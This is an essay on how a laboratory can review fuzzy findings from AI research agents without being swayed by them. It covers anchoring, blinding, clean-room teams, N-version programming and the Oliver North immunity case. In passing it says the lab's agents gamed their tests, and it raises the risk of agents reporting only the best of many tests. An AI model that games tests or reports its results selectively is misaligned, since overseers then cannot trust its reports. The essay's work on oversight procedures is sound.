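The conclusion is probably the most important thing to hide at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral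 aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers. False alarms from an AI made inexperienced readers much more suspicious of normal brain scans but did not change how often very experienced readers called them unremarkable.

Seeing an answer also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know, even though "I can't tell from this" is the correct answer to many fuzzy questions about AI safety. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when people had AI advice and nothing was at stake, the share of questions on which they withheld judgement was 30 percentage points lower, and their accuracy was 17 points lower.

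It is harder to decide whether reviewers should see an AI's confidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* attached random similarity scores to photographs of faces, and participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the suspect. But an AI's confidence is useful if it tends to be higher when the AI is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave 110 people advice from simulated AIs after they had answered alone, and their average accuracy rose from 55 to 73 percent. Among equally accurate AIs, those whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones helped people more. A laboratory should hide an agent's confidence from reviewers at least until it has checked whether that confidence tracks accuracy.

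Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students choose treatments for 15 patients each. The students recorded their own probabilities first, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The drop was 6.6 points when the AI also gave probabilities for its top two choices and 3.1 points when it didn't.

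The AI was right 73 percent of the time, so explanations helped on average. If the gain and the loss stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good only if the AI were right less than about 44 percent of the time. Unvetted findings may well be that unreliable in a programme that has just withdrawn 200 of them. Competent students who were appropriately unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong, which is a worrying result for expert reviewers.

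Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote a report can make a reviewer's judgement worse. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion on a scan was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI instead of a person. Those readers seem to have been usefully sceptical of the AI, and hiding the source would have removed that scepticism. Blinding might also fail, because the agents in Arcadia Impact's runs wrote in increasingly strange jargon that a reviewer would soon learn to recognise.

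The same goes for a question's origin. Reviewers who do not know that an agent chose to ask which lie detector works best may be less likely to wonder why anyone is asking about lie detectors. It seems better to tell them who chose the question, but only after they have written down what they would have asked.

### Judging before or after the AI

Seeing a number can pull people's estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) gave 289 people a number either before or after background information and then asked for an estimate. When the number came first, the average estimate was 51 percent of the way from the number to the true value. When the background came first, it was 68 percent of the way. Reading the background first therefore weakened the anchoring but did not eliminate it.

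*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of order more directly. In the first experiment, 150 people judged defendants from witness testimony, either before or after seeing what they thought was an AI's assessment. The supposed AI was right about two cases and wrong about one.

| | Judged before seeing the AI | Judged after seeing the AI |
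|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct in both cases when the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Correct with the wrong AI assessment on screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first protected people from the AI's mistake, but they also lost the benefit of its help. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again protected people, but the loss of help was not statistically significant, so the tradeoff may be better than it appeared in the first experiment.

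The results are less encouraging in the bottom row of the table, where everyone had to confirm or change the AI's assessment. When that assessment was wrong, people who had already judged the case did not do significantly better than the others. In the second experiment, 31.3 and 29.5 percent of the two groups correctly judged all three cases that the AI got wrong. Vicente and Matute's participants were also no better at resisting the AI after sorting tissue samples alone.

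In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who judged before seeing the AI's answer switched to its wrong answer, while 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. So an AI's wrong answer can lead people away from a correct judgement even when they don't adopt that answer. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide first, using the AI to flag possible mistakes, and having a third party make the final decision when the person and the AI disagree.

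Studies conflict on whether doctors do better when they see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians work through written cases. They scored 85 percent if they saw the AI's opinion first, 82 percent if they gave their own first, and 75 percent with only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI came second, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians did best when the advice came after their own diagnosis, and in that order they were also better at telling good advice from bad.

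Teams also sometimes benefit from early help. In *It Depends on the Timing*, teams made better decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of their discussion, though information is different from an opinion. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* found in two experiments that early advice improved decisions but made teams work less hard at understanding the problem together, which hurt them when the algorithm was poor.

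Requiring people to commit to a judgement first does not always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which this and similar techniques reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such techniques failed.

Much of the apparent conflict may come from differences in the AI's accuracy. In Everett and colleagues' study, the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so seeing its opinion early mostly helped them. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for a reviewer of unvetted findings. A reviewer who copied an AI that was right nine times in ten would be just as accurate, and would catch none of its errors. The laboratory needs reviewers who can disagree with the AI when it is wrong, and the experiments of Agudo and colleagues suggest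 that people do this better if they make their judgement before seeing its answer.

### Reviewing one claim in stages

Suppose the laboratory's agents now claim that a new honesty test is valid, meaning that models with high scores on it rarely lie when they do real work. They have given the test to 20 models and compared the scores with transcripts of those models at work. Joel, one of the few people who never heard about the March findings, will review the claim. A coordinator who will not judge it prepares the files. The review could go as follows:

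1. **Question.** The coordinator changes "Show that the honesty test is valid" to "Does a model's score on this test predict how often it lies in real work?" Joel writes down what result would convince him, what would count against the test, and whether he would have asked something else.
2. **Raw data.** Joel receives the test, the models' answers and the transcripts, without the agents' charts or summary. He does his own analysis and records the probability that the test is valid, the evidence he used and his reasons. He may answer that he cannot tell. The coordinator then locks the entry.
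3. **The AI's argument.** Joel reads the agents' conclusion and reasoning, but not their stated confidence. He marks which steps he has checked himself and which he is taking on trust.
4. **Any change.** Joel records a new probability next to the old one and names the fact or step that moved him. Nobody may overwrite the first entry.

Suppose Joel's first estimate is 40 percent because only three of the 20 models lied often, which he thinks gave the test few chances to fail. The agents then point out that those three models had the three lowest scores, which he had missed. He checks this, finds that it is true and raises his estimate to 65 percent. He would endorse being influenced in this way. But if the only reason he could give for the change was that the agents' argument was convincing, a second reviewer should look at the argument before anyone relies on the higher figure.

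*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for accountants, in which an AI's output stays hidden until the accountant has recorded an estimate, the main evidence and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make people cling to a wrong first answer. Joel might defend his 40 percent simply because it is on file. It would help if his colleagues treated a well-explained change as good reviewing rather than an admission of error.

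The agents should not see Joel's estimate before they write their argument, because they might repeat it and Joel could mistake the repetition for confirmation. When clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues answered first, the AI received their answers along with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI had not seen them.

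### What still reaches a blind reviewer

Joel has to read the agents' argument to check it, and reading it exposes him like anyone else. Blinding protects his first estimate, but not the critique that follows. The critique is often more valuable, since a reviewer is supposed to find subtle errors in an argument. The medical students had all committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's explanations, and wrong explanations still misled them.

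The best reply is that the stages at least make the influence measurable. Researchers often calculate how far someone moved towards advice as a share of how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the agents put the chance that the test is valid at 90 percent, Joel's weight is (65 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.5. He doesn't see their estimate until he has finished. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored their view, and 1 would mean he adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 among pathologists who assessed samples alone and then again with an AI, and the AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure.

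It is hard to tell from one weight whether the reviewer was right to move. Over many reviews, though, the laboratory could compare the weights for claims that later held up with the weights for claims that failed. A reviewer who averages 0.7 for the sound claims and 0.1 for the unsound ones is learning from good arguments and resisting bad ones, while a reviewer who averages 0.5 for both is moving by the same amount whether or not the AI is right. Khanna and colleagues could make a similar comparison because their students had recorded a first estimate. They found that explanations made students revise their beliefs further, and that this effect was larger when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

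The laboratory may never learn which fuzzy claims were sound. It could partly get around this by planting a few arguments it already knows to be flawed and measuring how much they change people's estimates. This only works if the planted flaws resemble the real ones, and the subtle errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about are the hardest to imitate. Measuring a large influence also doesn't remove it. The laboratory can use the measurement to decide whose second estimate to discount, and the first estimate remains on file for anyone who prefers it.

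Joel's first estimate has a weakness too, because the agents chose the data. A similar problem arose in the Mayfield case. The Inspector General notes that a computer search of millions of prints is designed to find the closest non-matches as well as the true source, so it returns the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. Ken Smith, a member of the international panel, had seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved candidates from computer searches. Even an examiner who knew nothing about the suspect or a colleague's opinion would have been looking at an unusually misleading print.

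Agents that try many tests and report only the best one create the same problem. Suppose they design 20 useless honesty tests, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking valid by luck. The chance that at least one looks valid is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If Joel sees only that one, he can analyse it blind, honestly and competently, and still conclude that it works. A second reviewer, working blind and independently on the same data, would probably make the same mistake.

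The coordinator can reduce this risk by giving Joel every test the agents tried, if the provenance record lists them all. Better still, Joel could choose five new models and collect fresh data himself. Neither step addresses the agents' choice of question. Joel can say in the first stage that he would have asked something else, but by then he has read their question and may find it hard to think of another. To find out what he would have asked, the coordinator would have to give him the general problem before mentioning the honesty test.

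## Can a separate team give an independent answer?

Joel read the agents' question before he could think of his own. A laboratory can avoid this by giving the general problem to an unexposed team, which it keeps away from the unvetted findings so that the team can examine the same question afresh. Software companies call this arrangement a clean room and have used it for decades, mostly to build something compatible with a rival's product without copying it.

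### How a clean room works

In clean-room design, one group studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does, without including any of its code. A reviewer, often a lawyer, removes anything the company has no right to use. A second group that has never seen the original then writes a new program from the specification. In the early 1980s Phoenix Technologies used this method to make its own version of the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer, so that other manufacturers could sell compatible machines.

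The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), guidance from a US legal research institute, calls the people who study the original the "dirty team" and the people who build the new product the "clean team". Some clean rooms have a monitor, who checks everything that goes to the clean team. If the monitor finds protected information in the specification, the dirty team has to rewrite it. The clean team may also send its questions through the monitor, who reads the answers before passing them on.

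A company called Altai set up a clean team only after contamination had occurred, so its case is closer to the laboratory's. Altai had hired a programmer, Claude Arney, from its rival Computer Associates. Digital Law Online says that Arney had kept a listing of one of his old employer's programs and used it to write a program called OSCAR. About 30 percent of OSCAR's first version came from the older program. According to the legal website Casebriefsco, Altai used the copied code in its products from 1985 until August 1988, by which time Computer Associates had found out and sued.

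Altai then tried to keep whatever it could legitimately use and replace the rest. It locked away Arney's copy of the code, excluded him from the work, and gave a description to eight programmers who had not helped write OSCAR. The trial judge, George Pratt, ruled that the old version had infringed copyright but the new one had not.

The new version still had quite a similar structure. Digital Law Online describes this as unsurprising, since programs that do the same job often resemble each other. The same issue arose when Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, a processor's low-level instructions. For the trial, an engineer received the hardware but neither company's microcode, and wrote his own. Tech Monitor reported that NEC thought the result was very similar to Intel's code, while Intel saw significant differences. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy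 Victory* reports that Judge William Gray ruled that NEC had not infringed the copyright. He attributed some of the similarities to what the chip had to do.

People who have never been in contact may produce similar work because the task leaves them little choice. Likewise, a laboratory that uses a separate team hopes that if both teams conclude that probe X works, they agree because the probe does work.

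### Who writes the question?

Most of the roles have an obvious counterpart in a laboratory:

| Role | In software | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty team | Studies the original and writes the specification | Dana and other exposed staff list the topics that the March findings covered |
| Monitor | Removes protected material from documents and messages | Removes conclusions, favoured methods and loaded terms |
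| Clean team | Builds a product from the specification | Investigates the question and records an answer |
| Manager | Chooses the people and enforces the rules | A coordinator tracks who has read what, and compares the two teams' answers |

The specification is harder to adapt to research. Phoenix's specification was supposed to leave out only IBM's code and pass on the ideas, because the new BIOS had to do everything that IBM's did. The laboratory wants its specification to leave out certain ideas, including the agents' sense of which methods are promising and which questions are worth asking.

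Suppose Dana writes this question for the clean team: "Which signals inside a model best reveal that it is lying?" The question repeats none of the withdrawn findings, so a monitor checking for them would approve it. But it passes on the framing of lying as a detection problem and implies that the answer is inside the model.

Dana can't fix this just by finding more neutral words, because she would choose those too. In an early software experiment, three sets of programmers received specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three specifications. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson called the independence "syntactic only".

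A better source is something written before the exposure. The laboratory's plan from 28 February, written before anyone had read the agents' findings, gives equal weight to detecting lies and to finding out whether training causes them. For a subject the agents introduced, such as the honesty test, there may be no such document. The coordinator could then ask a researcher at another institution to write the question, telling them only that the subject is whether models are truthful with the people testing them. This still reveals that someone thought the subject needed another look, but it reveals much less than Dana's version.

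A broad question has its own drawback, which is that the team may never get round to probe X. The coordinator could therefore ask several questions in order, and lock each answer before revealing the next:

1. What should the laboratory study about models that mislead their testers?
2. How could it find out whether a model is lying?
3. Does this probe separate honest answers from dishonest ones in data that the team collects itself?

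By the last question the team knows that somebody is interested in probes, but not whether the agents thought this one worked.

Choosing a monitor is also hard. Someone who has not read the March findings may not recognise traces of them, while someone who has may share their framing and fail to notice it. The Sedona Conference describes a similar tradeoff between outsiders, who are more impartial, and insiders, who know the technology better. The laboratory could use one of each. The insider would look for leaked claims, and the outsider would list every assumption in the wording.

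### Twenty-seven programs

Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. Engineers have studied this problem in N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together on only one input in a million. The very high reliability expected of the method depends on the failures being independent.

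Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. They sent any questions by email, so that nobody would accidentally reveal information in conversation.

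Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 tests with joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

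In a preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared appeared at both universities, so distance did not prevent shared faults. In one case, programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They could do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for these mistakes.

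They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. They also suggest that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, ordinary checking could make the remaining errors more alike, since the people who design the checks may share the misconceptions behind them. Bowkis and colleagues have a similar worry about AI research, that the errors left after review are the ones people don't notice.

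### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students said the experiment had not tested the method properly. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

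In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as any in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether failures are independent. They said the UCLA specification was longer because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which would have made the programs less diverse.

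Their reply is one side's account, but other researchers gave them some support. A NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion. Butler and Finelli also argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that it is not safe to assume independence as an axiom.

Using several versions greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. However, the programs' failure rates imply that three independent programs would have failed on only about one in a million. The experiment also used a small programming task with a right answer. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with research teams answering a fuzzy question, where there may be even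 more shared assumptions and no trusted program to reveal them.

### What a second endorsement is worth

The value of a second team depends heavily on how often it makes the first team's mistakes. Suppose two teams each have the clean reviewer's invented rates, endorsing 90 percent of true findings and 10 percent of false ones. Each team is then 9 times as likely to endorse a true finding as a false one. If the teams are independent, they both endorse 81 percent of true findings (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 percent of false ones (0.1 × 0.1), so they are 81 times as likely to both endorse a true finding as a false one.

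If their errors are correlated, the probability that both endorse a finding is:

q² + r q(1 − q)

q is the share of findings that each team endorses, and r is the correlation between their verdicts, which is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The q² term is the value if the teams are independent, and the rest is the extra agreement due to correlation. For a yes-or-no verdict, the variance is q(1 − q), and multiplying it by r gives the covariance between two teams with the same q. The formula has to be applied separately to true and false findings because q is different for each.

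With a correlation of 0.3 in both cases, the teams jointly endorse 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 83.7 percent of true findings and 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.7 percent of false ones. They are now only about 23 times as likely to jointly endorse a true finding as a false one.

| Correlation | Odds in favour of truth from a joint endorsement | Chance the finding is true, if half of all findings are | Chance the finding is true, if one in five is |
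|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 to 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 43 to 1 | 98% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 23 to 1 | 96% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 80% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 69% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second team's agreement multiplies the odds that a finding is true by about 2.5 instead of 9. Nearly all of the loss comes from false findings, since both teams endorse 37 in 1,000 of them instead of 10. A laboratory should therefore worry more about whether both teams would accept the same bad argument than about whether they agree for the same good reasons.

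The second team is still useful. If only one finding in five is true, it raises the chance that an endorsed finding is true from 69 to 85 percent. The danger is assuming the chance is now 95 percent.

With these numbers, if the first team endorses a finding and the second rejects it, the odds that the finding is true don't change, because this happens with 6.3 percent of true findings and 6.3 percent of false ones. The laboratory would have to look at the reasons each team gave.

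The laboratory would also have trouble measuring the correlation. With these error rates, two independent teams would agree about 82 percent of the time, and two teams with a correlation of 0.3 would agree about 87 percent. Over 200 findings, that is 164 agreements against 175, and chance could easily shift either number by five. In practice the laboratory would not know the error rates either. Looking for what makes teams err together is safer.

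### How separate teams become connected

The most ordinary route is conversation. By the earlier estimate, word of the findings could reach 35 of the laboratory's 40 staff in four weeks, and a clean team that eats lunch with everyone else will soon hear it too. The Sedona Conference suggests limiting contact between exposed people and the clean team, or copying the monitor on their messages. But the monitor won't see a remark made in the corridor, and a remark can hint at a result without mentioning it. If a member of the clean team hears that the probe group is celebrating, they can guess why. They should report it, so that the coordinator can separate the work they did before that day from the work they did after.

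Managers are harder to avoid because someone has to supervise both teams. The Sedona Conference accepts that an exposed executive may have to be involved, and suggests limiting them to general guidance or to approving or rejecting the final product. In research, the power to approve or reject gives a manager a lot of influence. A manager who believes in probe X could ask the clean team to check again only when it rejects a finding in the probe's favour. This would favour the probe in the same way as the staff's habit of retesting only failed probes. The manager may never mention the March findings and may sincerely believe they are being thorough. The coordinator can prevent this by fixing the number of checks in advance.

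Even if the laboratory words its question to the clean team carefully, the monitor's answers can reveal the laboratory's views. If the team asks whether it should bother with methods that question the model and the monitor replies "only if you have time," the team learns what the laboratory thinks of method Y. When a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent an answer to every programmer. The laboratory could similarly have the monitor correct errors in the laboratory's question but decline to say which approach looks promising.

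Shared training can lead people who have never spoken to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson mention two students at different universities whose programs tended to fail on the same inputs, though one had more than ten years of professional programming experience and the other had none. Experience evidently didn't protect against the shared mistakes. Phoenix stressed that its clean-room programmer had never worked with Intel's processors, which was good evidence that he had not copied. A laboratory might similarly include a psychologist who studies lying in people. The psychologist would know less about language models and would probably make more mistakes, but would be less likely to make the same ones as everyone else.

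Finally, both teams may consult the same AI model. Suppose the clean team never hears about the March findings, but uses the model behind the laboratory's agents to summarise the literature and check its code. If the agents made an error that the model tends to make, the clean team can pick up the same error from the model. Using the model that the laboratory retrained on the 200 findings would be worse. For software clean rooms, the Sedona Conference says that an AI tool is safe only if nobody trained it on the protected information.

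Switching to a different model might help less than expected. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs had made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle enclosing three points.

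Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting helps less when most of the voters make the same mistake. The experiment tested agents working alone, whereas people who consult an AI can notice when it is wrong. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat two teams as independent just because they use products from different companies.

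Knight and Leveson let their students use any reference books they liked, because separate companies might well use the same books. An AI assistant has more influence than a textbook because it will answer the team's exact question. The clean team could record its own answer before consulting an assistant, as Joel did before he read the agents' argument. The team could also log its questions to the assistant, so that the coordinator can check whether both teams got a crucial step from the same source.

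### Setting the team aside in time

A laboratory has to choose its unexposed team before it knows it needs one. On 31 March, when the staff discovered that the agents had gamed their tests, about five people had still not heard of the findings. Those five are probably not a good team. They may not have heard because they work on something else, in which case they know little about lying by models. On 28 February, the laboratory could have chosen six people for their knowledge of the subject and kept them away from the agents' reports.

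Keeping a team separate also requires a record of who is still unexposed to which findings. The Sedona Conference recommends listing the members of each team with the dates they joined and left, and considering a questionnaire about what they have already seen. A question like "Have you heard that probe X detects deception?" would expose anyone who hadn't, so it would be better to ask people to list what they have read or heard about the agents' work since 1 March.

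Staff rotation destroys this kind of separation. Suppose that each month the laboratory moves one person from the main group into its six-person clean team and one person out. After three months only half the original members are left, but the team may be exposed much sooner, because the first newcomer can tell the other five everything they know on the first morning. Clean team members can safely move to the main group, but they can't return afterwards.

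The team will therefore shrink unless the laboratory adds people from outside. New employees could start on the clean team, before they have read any of the agents' work. If the laboratory hires someone every two months and keeps each person on the team for six months, the team will have about three new hires at any time. They will know the laboratory's methods less well than any other staff, and they will need training from somebody who has not read the findings either.

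An unexposed team can also lose its independence after it finishes its work. Its members will want to read the March findings to see where they disagree, and once they have, they can no longer give an unexposed answer to a question about lying. The coordinator could make the comparison for them and ask them not to read the findings until the laboratory has another team ready.

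## Can an exposed researcher's judgement be shown to be independent?

A laboratory may run out of people who understand lying by language models and have never heard about the March findings. If Dana then says method Y does not deserve another year of funding, her colleagues must decide how much to trust her judgement. She can tell them she has put the findings out of her mind, but she has no good way of knowing whether that is true.

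American courts have struggled with a similar problem for decades. When the government forces people to talk and later prosecutes them, its witnesses may have heard what the defendants said.

### The rule in Kastigar

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government may not compel people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. It can make them testify if it grants them use immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the person who gave it. Prosecutors may still bring a case based on other evidence.

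In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), people who had refused to testify under a grant of immunity argued that it protected them too little, because their testimony might help a prosecutor in ways too subtle to detect. Justice Powell, writing for the Supreme Court, upheld the grant but put the burden of proof on the government. Once defendants show that they testified under immunity about related matters, they do not have to rely on prosecutors' good faith, because the prosecution must prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony."

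Suppose a man testifies under immunity that he hid stolen money in a barn. Prosecutors may not quote his testimony or use it as grounds to search the barn. They can use a neighbour's account of the barn if the police recorded it a month before the testimony. It is harder to show that the account is independent if the neighbour comes forward only after watching the man testify on television.

### Oliver North's testimony

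In November 1986 a Lebanese newspaper reported that the United States had secretly sold weapons to Iran. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, had been closely involved in the sales and in diverting the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. Congress opened an investigation, and so did Lawrence Walsh, an independent counsel (a prosecutor from outside the Justice Department).

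Congress wanted North's account quickly, so it gave him immunity, and in July 1987 he testified for six days on live national television. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* recounts that Walsh's office had warned that immunity might make it impossible to prosecute him. To prepare, FBI agents had already interviewed more than 80 important figures and summarized the interviews. Before North spoke, Walsh's team also sealed evidence and filed it with the court, which lawyers call "canning" it. The staff read newspaper clippings only after someone had cut out the forbidden parts, and they logged in the Douglass file every time one of them came across the testimony anyway.

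North's trial began in early 1989. Judge Gerhard Gesell excused potential jurors who remembered what North had told Congress. He instructed each witness to testify only from personal knowledge, and not to answer if they couldn't tell whether an answer came from their own memory or from North's testimony. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, Gesell dismissed one prospective witness who said he could not comply. In May the jury convicted North on three of twelve counts, for helping to obstruct Congress, destroying documents and accepting an illegal gift of a home security system.

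### Why shielding the prosecutors was not enough

In July 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside all three convictions in *United States v. Oliver L. North*. The court accepted that Walsh's staff had avoided any significant exposure to North's testimony, but many of the witnesses were "thoroughly soaked" in it. Officials at several government departments had studied and summarised it to prepare themselves or their superiors for questioning. One CIA lawyer had videotaped most of it and made notes on the transcripts.

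The testimony of Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, troubled the judges most. He testified to Congress before North did. After hearing North, he asked to come back, revised his account and recalled things he had not remembered the first time. He was later a key witness at the trial, where nobody tried to find out how much of his evidence came from North's testimony.

Gesell had checked that the prosecutors found each witness without North's help. The D.C. Circuit held that he should also have asked where the content of their testimony came from. It imagined a witness who saw something important, completely forgot it, and remembered it only when he heard the defendant testify under immunity. Even if the prosecutors had known the witness's name for months, they would still be using the defendant's testimony.

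The same applies to a research review. A coordinator who has never read the March findings can ask Dana fair questions about method Y, but that does not make Dana's answers independent.

The court did not think Gesell's warnings were enough either. A witness could not check every answer against what he had known before hearing North's testimony, and source confusion suggests that a sincere witness could easily get this wrong. It would not help much for a judge to read the transcripts in private, because he would recognise North's testimony only where a witness had attributed it to North.

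The court therefore ordered a hearing to review the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. Prosecutors would have to show that, more likely than not, no witness had used North's testimony. They could do this by proving either that a witness had never been exposed to the testimony or that prosecutors had recorded all of the witness's evidence before the exposure.

Canned testimony is useful because a court can compare two documents instead of relying on a witness's memory. Suppose an FBI summary from January 1987 records that a secretary saw North alter a memo, and she repeats this at the trial in 1989. She cannot have learned it from North's testimony, which he gave in July 1987. If she adds at the trial that he looked nervous, the summary does not show that she knew that detail before he testified.

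### Wald's objection

In her dissent in *United States v. Oliver L. North*, Chief Judge Patricia Wald found it striking that North's lawyers could not point to a single instance of "tainted" testimony, the legal term for testimony influenced in this way. The grand jury, which decides whether to charge someone, had heard almost all of its witnesses who mattered to the three convictions before North testified to Congress. She found only two relevant officials who testified after him, and one of them had already told the FBI much the same thing.

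This argument is good where an earlier record exists, because the defence could compare the two versions. It is weaker without one, since a memory refreshed by North's testimony would look like any other. Even McFarlane's case was less clear than it seemed, because, as Wald pointed out, nobody had identified a conflict between what he told the grand jury before North testified and what he said at the trial.

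Walsh asked the court to reconsider, and it issued a second ruling in November. In a dissent published with the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), Wald argued that the majority had made it practically impossible to prosecute anyone whose immunized testimony attracted national attention. Investigators cannot record every line of testimony in advance, because what one witness says often suggests new questions for an earlier one. A witness who wanted to protect the defendant could also make himself useless to the prosecution by watching the immunized testimony.

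Wald proposed a milder procedure. Prosecutors would first show that they had chosen their witnesses and questions independently, that the witnesses had received proper instructions, and that the defence had all the witnesses' earlier recorded statements. To get a hearing, the defence would then need some specific sign of taint, such as a witness whose memory had become suspiciously detailed. The prosecution would still have the final burden of proof.

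The majority softened their position, saying they had never meant to make canning the only option and that prosecutors could try to show by any method that a witness was unaffected. A judge might safely conclude this about someone who had only seen a newspaper headline, for example. But they also said prosecutors must show that North's testimony had not motivated a witness to come forward. And if a witness could not tell how much the exposure had affected him, that uncertainty would count against the prosecution. Wald complained that this still gave trial judges very little guidance on what would be enough.

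The Supreme Court declined to take the case, and Gesell began the hearing in September 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that McFarlane, the first witness, said North's "riveting" testimony had influenced his own account at the trial. Walsh, who had concluded that meeting the court's requirements would be extremely burdensome, asked to drop the case, and Gesell dismissed it on 16 September.

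McFarlane's admission suggests that the majority's worry was well founded, but it is not conclusive, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them and may have reasons to misreport it. For example, when North was called as a witness in the prosecution of his former superior, John Poindexter, he said he could not separate what he had seen himself from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. The trial judge decided that North was lying to help Poindexter and let North testify. The appeals court overturned Poindexter's convictions anyway, holding that prosecutors must rule out even influences that a witness cannot consciously account for. Chief Judge Abner Mikva objected that "a well timed case of amnesia" could let future witnesses escape testifying.

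Dana might also distort her answer. If she wants to save her papers on probe X, she could insist that the findings never affected her. If she is tired of reviewing, she could say that they have hopelessly biased her. Her colleagues should listen to her, but they need better evidence than her own account.

### Evidence with two sources

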